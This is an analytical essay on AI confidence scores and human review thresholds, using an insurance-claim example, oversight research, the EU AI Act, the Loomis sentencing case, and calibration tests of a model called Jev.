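People did better than the AI only when $x$ was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer would be right half the time. The best threshold was therefore a little under 70% confidence. A cautious-looking threshold of 90% would have sent people many statements on which they did worse than the AI.

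In a second stage, the researchers tested five policies on new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with only three possible estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate for each case | 74.7% |
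| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

If the AI had decided every case, it would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide only the cases where it was confident and giving people the rest did better, so people contributed something. But showing them the AI's estimate on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

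Showing people the AI's estimate helped by 3.4 points when they had to decide on every statement, because the estimate was very useful for statements on which the AI was confident. Once the AI decides those itself, people see only estimates near the middle, which are of little use to them. An organization with a good threshold may therefore gain almost nothing by also showing them the number.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the participants' mistakes in using the AI to overconfidence in their own judgment. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain.

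The participants were amateurs, and the rule treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the time people spend on review. An experienced handler with the claim file would probably be more accurate than the AI over a wider range of confidence numbers, which would justify a higher threshold. An insurer could estimate its own curve from claims that handlers decided with the AI's number on the screen, if it later learned the right answers.

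### A threshold set by staff capacity

An insurer with ten handlers may set its threshold so that they have time to review the claims that fall below it. This can be reasonable, since checking costs money, but it doesn't establish whether the claims just above the threshold are safe to pass.

U.S. Bank had evidence that its alert threshold was in the wrong place. The bank used software to look for signs of money laundering and capped the number of alerts it produced. The software did not use a language model. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, the caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. It had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

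From 2007, the bank tested samples of alerts just below the cutoff, which investigators would normally never have seen. In November 2011, its staff concluded that about half of the transactions in these samples over the previous year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

A later review of part of the period found that the limits on alerts had kept the bank from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for this and other failures. The case resembles what Meyer and Rowan predicted, that organizations avoid inspecting procedures that may not work, though FinCEN's simpler explanation is that the bank was saving money on staff.

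The test was good. At its prices, the insurer should keep adding handlers as long as more than 10% of the claims just above the threshold are wrong. If it can't afford to, it will at least know roughly what the shortage of handlers costs.

### A model update that shifts the scores

A threshold can also stop working even if nobody changes it. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 claims that the informative system sent to handlers scored between 85% and 90%, and 700 of them were wrong. Then the vendor releases a new model that is no more accurate but scores these claims five points higher. Now 9,000 claims pass, with 910 errors instead of 210, and the dashboard shows a two-thirds drop in the handlers' workload. The ranking is as good as before, so an insurer that reviewed the lowest 3,000 scores instead of using a fixed cutoff would notice no difference.

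A real improvement can have the same effect on workload. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their best rule would work with other AI systems, assuming that people would respond to calibrated estimates as before.

| Source of the estimate | AI's accuracy alone | Share of cases sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, token probabilities | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probability | 67.5% | 33.2% |
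| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, stated probability | 86.4% | 13.9% |

Switching from GPT-4o to Sol cuts the human workload by more than two-thirds, for a good reason. Using the probability GPT-4o states instead of its token probabilities also cuts the workload, but accuracy falls to about what you would get by calling every statement true. A manager who saw only the workload couldn't tell the good change from the bad one.

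The insurer can fix this by recalibrating on cases with known answers. For short answers, such as the date of a burst pipe, it can run the new version on claims it has already checked and compare the results, so handlers don't have to check anything again. It also needs to know that something has changed. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a 2026 lawsuit in California, agreed to tell each other which version of each AI model they would use and to disclose any later change to a prompt within three business days.

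### Passed cases that nobody samples

If the insurer records only the errors that handlers find, it will count 1,290 for the informative system and 150 for the uninformative one, so the better system will look almost nine times worse. Dividing the 150 by all 10,000 claims would give an error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 15%. Recalibrating on the reviewed claims wouldn't reveal the problem either, because none of them scored above 90%.

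Checking a random sample of passed claims would show the difference between the two scores. In a sample of 200, a checker would expect to find about 6 errors with the informative score and 30 with the uninformative one.

The *Cerebras* parties agreed to this kind of test. They will sample the documents the AI excludes, and elusion should not exceed 3%. A week earlier, a judge in the same federal district refused to order similar disclosures in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn was using a language model to make the final decision on each document, while people checked samples from each category. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates but hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what it had produced.

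It's hard to find a deficiency in documents you have never seen. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (Minerva26, 2026) advises parties to negotiate for these figures at the start of a case, which is also good advice for a company buying AI software.

Even sampling the passed cases can miss errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, 24 people reviewed documents from an opioid archive with the help of older ranking software. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team sampled the documents it had set aside and found no responsive ones, which implied that the review had caught every responsive document, a recall of 100%. A random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that reviewers had wrongly marked some responsive documents as irrelevant, and the check missed these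 because it sampled only documents that the software had discarded. The software had also learned from the reviewers' mistakes.

The 64% is uncertain, because it depends on 73 documents that one expert marked responsive in a sample of 1,000. After seeing a language model's reasoning, the expert decided that ten more were responsive. But such changes are far too small to explain the difference between 64% and 100%. Judges in two large American cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, had already rejected plans to sample only the discarded documents.

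The insurer could have the same problem with its informative score. If handlers catch 80% of the 1,290 errors sent to them, they miss 258, which is more than the 210 that passed without review. To find the errors handlers missed, somebody would have to sample the claims they had already approved.

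## Who is answerable when the number was wrong

Suppose the insurer's manager sets the review threshold at 95%. The system summarizes another claim for a flooded kitchen, gives its summary a confidence score of 94%, and sends it to a handler, who accepts it after three minutes. The summary dates the burst pipe to 3 March, two days before the customer's policy began. The plumber's invoice, deep in the file, gives the date as 8 March. The insurer refuses the claim, and the customer pays £8,200 for repairs that the policy covered.

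The vendor, the manager and the handler all contributed to this mistake, and each has a defense.

| | Decision | Likely defense | Records that would test the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Put 94% beside the summary | The manual told buyers to test the scores on their own files | The manual, and any test results behind the score |
| Manager | Sent everything below 95% to a handler | The rule worked, because a person saw this summary | Error rates near the threshold, and each handler's workload |
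| Handler | Accepted the summary | The screen showed 94%, and the queue left three minutes per claim | Time stamps, and the handler's decisions on similar claims |

A 95% threshold is stricter than the 90% the insurer needed at the earlier costs of £20 for a check and £200 for a missed error. But the £200 is the insurer's own average loss, and the handler had no say in whose losses to count. This customer lost £8,200, and using that figure instead would put the threshold at $1 - 20/8200$, or about 99.8%.

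The insurer's prices also help the handler. If the 94% was accurate, a £20 check would have saved the company only £12 on average. But the manager had asked for a review, so the handler would still have to explain why three minutes was enough.

### What the stored number proves

The log can prove that the system gave the summary 94% and that the handler accepted it, but not that the 94% was wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated system gets 6 in 100 of these answers wrong. If answers marked 94% were right only 80% of the time, an error would be about 3.3 times as likely (20% instead of 6%). The mistake is therefore some evidence that the number was too high, which is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to blame the vendor.

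A few hundred stored numbers are much stronger evidence. Among 200 summaries marked 94%, about 12 should be wrong if the number is accurate, and about 40 if the true rate is 80%. Chance would rarely move the count of 12 by more than seven either way, so the insurer could easily tell the two rates apart. But it would need to know which summaries were wrong, including those that handlers accepted, and it won't know that unless it checks a sample.

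People can also use the same log to identify a bad threshold. If 15% of the summaries with confidence scores just above 95% are wrong, the manager can no longer say that the rule was reasonable, at least after the point when someone could have counted the errors.

The confidence number can also count against the handler who checks the summaries. If the number is accurate, a handler who catches every error should reject about 12 of 200 summaries marked 94%. The chance that all 200 are right is $0.94^{200}$, about four in a million. A handler who rejected none therefore either had an unusually good batch from an underconfident system or missed errors. If every handler in the office has the same record, the more likely cause is the workload or the design of the screen.

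An insurer can fairly ask a handler why they accepted a summary marked 55% only if low numbers do identify worse summaries. The handler may have a good reason, such as having checked the date against the invoice, but the software needs a place to record it. If the insurer asks for written reasons only when handlers disagree with the system, agreeing becomes easier.

### Blame for the nearest person

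*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

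One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, when it was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

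The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design. It also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish objects to treating the operators' mistakes as separate from the equipment and management that led to them. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

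Like the operators, the handler with the 94% summary acted on a reading that didn't reflect what they cared about. But Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, and much of it is press coverage. It is good evidence that operators can take too much of the blame, but it can't show how often they do, or whether courts assign blame the way the press does.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. It says the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. One of its examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect facial recognition match.

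Green would make the institution answerable before anything goes wrong. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would then review both. The insurer's manager would have to show that handlers catch enough errors in three minutes before relying on them.

Human oversight can work better than Green's argument might suggest. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who decided only the cases where the AI was unsure raised overall accuracy slightly above the AI's own. But that result came from measuring where people did better. Green wants this kind of evidence, and merely putting a person at the end of the process doesn't provide it.

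### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

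They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a notice on the login screen. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will do this, and argue that a notice shouldn't be enough because the article requires oversight to be effective.

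Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate, although these authorities can do serious harm by acting on a mistaken match.

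The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. It must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them.

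These duties probably wouldn't apply to the kitchen claim, because the insurance uses that the Act lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If they did apply, the provider would have to explain how to interpret the 94%, and the insurer would have to give the handler enough support to question it. Three minutes per claim might well be too little. Neither article covers who should compensate the customer.

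Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, even though the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions that contribute to it. They think Article 26 can be read to give deployers a similar duty, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake would be difficult, because a single decision is rarely enough evidence and restaging the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told the overseers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. The handler's three minutes would be useful evidence, though they might reflect the pace the manager set more than the handler's inattention.

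The experts may also find that the evidence has been deleted. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, so the logs could be gone by the time a customer complains. The article doesn't require the logs to include a confidence number or the reviewer's response to it.

Like the Article 13 duties, these don't apply yet, and much of the practical detail is still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

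Data protection law already offers another route to accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under the EU Court of Justice's ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, a decision can count as automated if an earlier automated score decisively determined it, even when a person had the power to decide otherwise. An organization whose staff nearly always follow the score might therefore struggle to argue that a human made the decision.

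### A risk score at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), after a judge used a risk score in sentencing. The score came from COMPAS, a statistical tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using the criminal file and an interview. COMPAS is not a language model, and its score is a prediction about the defendant, not a confidence number. The case is relevant because the judge had the final say and used a number from a system that nobody in the courtroom could inspect.

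Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS gave him high scores for all three types of risk it measured. The sentencing report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

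Loomis argued that using the score violated the right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, but limited how judges can use such scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. The judge must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and include five cautions:

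- The maker has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
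- The tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The cautions about groups and local testing would also apply to the 94% on the handler's screen. The court expected judges to disagree with the score when other evidence contradicted it, and noted that the state corrections department expected its own staff to disagree in about 10% of cases. An insurer could use a similar disagreement rate as a rough check on its handlers, though the right rate depends on how often its system is wrong.

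The ruling left nobody clearly answerable for the score. The judge had mentioned it when ruling out probation, but later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. Requiring judges to give independent reasons for a sentence protects defendants from one based on the score alone. It probably also makes a wrong score harder to challenge on appeal, because the judge can point to the other reasons.

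### Whether the warnings work

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. They considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants didn't get better at identifying which defendants had reoffended.

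The researchers tried to make the warnings more effective. Simpler language gave essentially the same result, as did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect of doubtful significance. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment, people followed the advice less, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth.

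These results suggest that people noticed the warnings but couldn't use them to tell good scores from bad ones. The warnings describe the tool's general weaknesses, but a judge deciding one defendant's case needs to know whether that defendant's score is wrong. Li and colleagues' warning about an overconfident AI had a similar problem, since it made people reject more good advice.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested lay people making bail decisions, while the Wisconsin rules apply to trained judges passing sentence. Judges might respond differently, especially if they have to explain their decisions in writing. Still, a vendor that puts "scores may be inaccurate" in its manual has little reason to expect the warning to change what users do. The warning may be more useful to the vendor in a later dispute, as proof that the buyer knew the scores could be wrong.

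### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Rulings about a language model's confidence number are hard to find. The closest recent cases involve facial recognition, where software compares two images and may report a match score. The score typically measures how similar the images are, which isn't the probability that they show the same person.

In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, labeled Jason Killinger a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes body-camera footage in which the arresting officer, Richard Jager, suggests that Killinger might have a double but also cites the 100% match. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, according to the lawsuit described in International Business Times UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

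Killinger sought to hold the casino and the city responsible as well as the officer. The casino settled with him before trial. In March 2026, a federal judge allowed him to add the city to the lawsuit over its poor training, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports. By then, Jager had attended a training session on facial recognition and said he wouldn't make the same decision again. The judge didn't decide whether the city was liable, or what a "100% match" should mean in law.

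The case also shows how an institution can avoid making a record. A Reno detective who had concluded that Jager wrongly jailed Killinger testified that she was ordered not to write a report about it, according to a local news report listed by the AI Incident Database.

A more modest label didn't prevent a similar arrest in Florida. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 for a crime in a city he had never visited. According to the ACLU of Florida, the software had identified Dillon only as a "possible match" from grainy photographs. A restaurant employee then picked his picture from a lineup that the lawsuit calls unreliable, and police obtained a warrant. The lawsuit also alleges that police concealed evidence of Dillon's innocence. If they did, a more modest label would have done little to protect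 him.

### Does a precise number make blame easier to assign?

Either side in the dispute over the kitchen claim can cite a figure like 94%. The handler can say it meant the summary was almost certainly right, and the manager can reply that it was below the threshold and therefore a warning. A vague label such as "high confidence" would allow the same argument. But the exact figure makes it look as though the handler had specific information about this claim, so it may well shift blame toward the handler in the first days after a complaint. Elish predicts something similar, though nobody appears to have tested this by comparing exact figures with vague labels.

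A precise confidence number can also hide a fault in the system. When an answer given 94 percent confidence is wrong, the vendor can call it one of the expected six in a hundred, and the customer can't show otherwise without records of the other answers given that score.

Sometimes there are no other cases to examine. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command tender in which officials may use AI to highlight the strengths and weaknesses of bids. Officials make the final decision, but the notice says that any report the tool generates "is not saved". The law firm asks how a losing bidder could test whether the tool made a mistake. It also mentions that Salient CRGT, a bidder in another contest, accused an agency of relying on AI instead of its own evaluators but dropped the argument, seemingly for lack of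 information.

With good records, an exact number makes blame easier to assign. A vendor that prints 94% has made a claim that others can check, if it has said what the number refers to. Measuring a success rate of 94% to within two points takes about 540 checked answers, and the customer's lawyer can ask to see them. If the vendor never tested the number, its precision becomes evidence against the vendor. If the vendor tested it only on other companies' files, the lawyer can ask why the insurer never repeated the test on its own files.

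False precision protects different people in different cases. An insurer that records each confidence score with the model version, the threshold, the claims handler's action and the outcome can work out whether the vendor's score, the manager's rule or the handler's review failed. If it keeps only a score, such as 94%, and the name of the handler who clicked "accept", the handler is the easiest person to blame.

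## What makes a confidence number worth having

Intelligence agencies argued about false precision long before "94%" appeared beside an insurance claim. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official soon asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed much less. When Kent asked the other board members, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

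Kent and a colleague responded with a table that tied phrases to numbers.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent dropped an earlier draft with eleven phrases because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", disliked even five, and one of them thought the table gave language a "bogus precision". The agencies never adopted the table as a shared vocabulary, and according to a later CIA note, Kent's efforts to quantify these judgments "did not prevail".

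US agencies eventually adopted something similar. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives seven probability ranges with matching phrases, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts resisted exact figures, and the National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested that objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a tournament, on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasters had given percentages, which the researchers rounded to the coarser categories that official reports use: seven for phrases like those in the directive, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for wording such as "we assess". Rounding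 consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

The size of the loss depends on the number of categories. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster uses every probability from 0% to 100% equally often. The expected Brier score is 1/6, and rounding to the midpoints of $k$ equal categories makes it worse by a proportion of

$$\frac{1}{2k^2}$$

Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of their category makes the expected score about 1% worse with seven categories, 6% worse with three and 12.5% worse with two. The loss is larger for rare events. If the true chance is 1%, rounding it up to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories, makes the expected score more than a third worse. Jeffrey Friedman made the same observation about the real forecasts, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in very rare events.

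Rounding a forecast loses nothing useful when the extra digits are noise. The tournament's forecasters had useful information in their extra digits, but every question had an outcome that judges could record, and many forecasters had training or worked in teams. The study is good evidence that precision helps when forecasts are scored, but it can't show that an analyst or a language model produces useful digits when nobody scores them.

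An insurer could run the same test on its own records. If replacing each percentage with "high", "medium" or "low" doesn't worsen the Brier score, the exact figures add nothing.

### A check that a buyer can run

The insurer first has to choose an event that a person can verify, such as "the date in the summary is the date the pipe burst, according to the file". Then it has to sample its own claims, including ones that passed without review, and have people label each answer right or wrong without seeing the confidence number.

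An organization shouldn't simply use its existing database as the answer key to check an AI's answers. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used an AI model to find facts in Texas police reports of car crashes, such as whether drugs were involved. They compared its answers with the codes that officers had entered on the form and with the judgments of people who read the same reports. On drugs, the model's agreement was 0.48 with the codes and 0.96 with the readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Officers had often described drug use in the report without entering the code, so many correct answers looked wrong when checked against the codes.

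The number of cases depends on how exact the result must be. To measure a success rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with the usual 95% confidence interval, the insurer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

| True success rate | Within 3 points | Within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 385 cases | 139 cases |
| 80% | 683 cases | 246 cases |
| 60% | 1,025 cases | 369 cases |

At £20 a check, confirming that answers scored near 90% are right about that often costs £7,700 for a margin of error of three percentage points, or about £2,800 for five. The £7,700 pays for 385 checks, all on answers scored near 90%. If a fifth of all answers score near 90%, a purely random sample would need about 1,925 answers to include that many. Drawing a set number from each band of scores is cheaper, with the bands weighted by how common they are when calculating overall figures.

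The insurer can then plot the stated confidence in each band against the share of answers that were right. Calibrated numbers fall on the diagonal. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, did this for Jev, the commercial model that Brom and Weigang audited, using public data. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories. Its average confidence was 88.1%, but it was right 79.5% of the time. Answers with 100% confidence, which made up 41% of the total, were right 97.5% of the time, while answers with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

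The same labels can test discrimination. A hundred checks are enough for a system as good as Two-level, but a weaker signal requires more. If the true rates were 86% and 74%, the insurer would need about 170 cases in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

A good result applies only to the version of the model that the insurer tested. The insurer should record the version, keep the labelled cases, and run them again after each update. It should also add new claims to the set, because the old ones gradually stop resembling the claims it handles.

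### Repairing the numbers

Recalibrating confidence numbers takes far fewer labelled cases than checking them. Islam fitted a single temperature to 50 labelled messages and cut the typical calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, while using 400 labels cut it to 0.058. Fifty cases can be enough because they all help to estimate one constant, whereas confirming the success rate among cases given 90% confidence requires many cases at that level. The insurer still needs the larger sample to find out whether the recalibration worked.

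On the crash reports, Rafe and Das cut calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069 by fitting a correction to half of the reports and testing it on the other half. Fitting separate corrections for eleven of their questions improved calibration on ten and slightly worsened it on the one about vehicle defects. They couldn't fit corrections for five other questions, which had too few positive cases. The labelling took each reader about 3.4 hours.

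Recalibration can't recover information the model never supplied. In 6.2% of Islam's messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, so neither rescaling the probabilities nor having a reviewer check Jev's second choice would reveal it.

Another common fix is to ask the model the same question several times. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared this method with the model's stated confidence numbers and with its hedging words, such as "probably", which they converted to numbers using people's ratings. The table shows their results for GPT-5-mini on three sets of factual questions, with calibration error (lower is better) followed by AUROC (higher is better).

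| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 0.29, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.79 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.71 | 0.11, 0.81 |
| Hedging words, when told to hedge | 0.34, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.67 |

Confidence based on repeated answers was much better calibrated than the stated number on two of the three sets, but overall it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An insurer with labelled claims could use them to recalibrate the stated numbers, so paying for several runs of every summary may not be worthwhile. Without labelled claims, paying for repeated runs looks more worthwhile.

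Developers can also change the training. A model that earns a point for each right answer learns to act certain, because it loses nothing by being overconfident. A proper scoring rule adds a cost. Suppose the model earns a point for a right answer, and then loses the squared difference between its stated confidence $q$ and the outcome. If its chance of being right is $a$, it expects to earn

$$a - \left[a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2\right] = a^2 - (q-a)^2$$

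The model does best by stating $q = a$. It then scores $a^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so it gains nothing by choosing bad answers just because their outcome is easy to predict.

The results depend on the model as well as the reward. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its reward was 1 if the chosen option was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. If an option is right 70% of the time, this reward raises its probability when the model gives it less than 70% and lowers it when the model gives it more. Training reduced the median calibration error from 0.144 to 0.128, but the model was still inaccurate, and its confidence remained almost useless for ranking answers.

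### Jev, a model sold on its confidence

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026 with confidence as one of its main selling points. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that a model that is right 95% of the time can't automate a task unless it indicates which answers fall in the other 5%. He promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer. The *Introduction* in TypeSafe's documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" among the ways to use them.

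Jev returns probabilities for the possible answers to a question instead of writing text. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the user supplies a document and asks yes/no, multiple-choice, or rating-scale questions about it. Jev could sort the kitchen claim by cause or check whether the file contains an invoice, but it can't summarize the claim. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and hasn't published the details.

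In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) argues for reading a probability from a model's internal state, after training on outcomes. Hume distrusts confidence numbers that a model writes as text and expects this probability to be more reliable.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, replies that no seller can promise calibration to every buyer. Suppose two insurers send Jev the same brief note about a wet kitchen, and it gives both a 70% chance that a pipe burst. Burst pipes might account for 85% of such notes in the first insurer's town, which has old plumbing, but only 40% in the second's, which is beside a river. The same 70% can't be calibrated for both.

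Molas's argument is strongest when the answer depends on facts that aren't in the document. It is weaker for a question like whether a contract contains a termination clause, because the answer doesn't depend on the town. But one company's contracts may be harder to read than another's, so the same score could still mean different things.

*The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) makes a much harsher claim in its headline: 83% confidence and 19% accuracy. Those figures match a test posted on GitHub, which Islam quotes, in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. Nobody can predict a fair die correctly more than about one time in six, so the low accuracy doesn't show a flaw in Jev. The 82.9% average probability is a real error, but a test on pure chance is a poor guide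 to how well Jev would sort documents.

Independent tests on real text also found miscalibration, though of different kinds. Rafe and Das had Jev answer questions about 195,857 crash reports and compared a sample of its answers with 2,416 human judgments. Jev ranked the cases well, but its probabilities averaged 4.8% when the true rate was 2.7%. Rounding caused part of the problem, because the lowest probability Jev could give was 1% and several of the events were rarer than that. An insurer looking for a type of fraud that occurs in one claim in 500 would have the same problem. Over 10,000 claims, probabilities of at least 1% would add up to 100 or more expected frauds when there were 20.

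Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev and 19 language models on 15 tasks from social science, such as labelling the emotion in a message. The language models wrote a number from 0 to 100 when asked for their confidence. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157, which was better than 16 of the language models, but Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had errors of only 0.066 to 0.075. On these tasks, the best written numbers were better calibrated than Jev's probabilities, which TypeSafe had trained to be calibrated, although Hume's objection to written confidence is sound in principle. Sonnet 5's advantage disappeared when the researchers grouped the answers differently, while Opus 5 stayed ahead.

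Tasks differed widely around the median. Jev's error was 0.063 when it identified features of Indian English, the lowest of any model, but 0.538 on a task about empathy in peer-support conversations. It gave 78% of its answers on the empathy task a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of them were right. An insurer that had checked Jev on dialect and then used it on empathy would have accepted most of the answers without review, and most of those would have been wrong.

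*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated seven political science studies. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on all eight tasks in the comparison. Jev's probabilities were not consistently better than those of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that anyone can run. So a buyer who wants informative probabilities for short answers may not need a special product.

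Jev's numbers can still be useful for routing. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answer when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median of 67.8%. Routing worked despite Jev's miscalibration because its less confident answers were usually worse. Islam found that about 58% to 60% of the banking messages could skip review with 95% of their answers correct, provided the threshold was based on measured accuracy rather than Jev's stated confidence.

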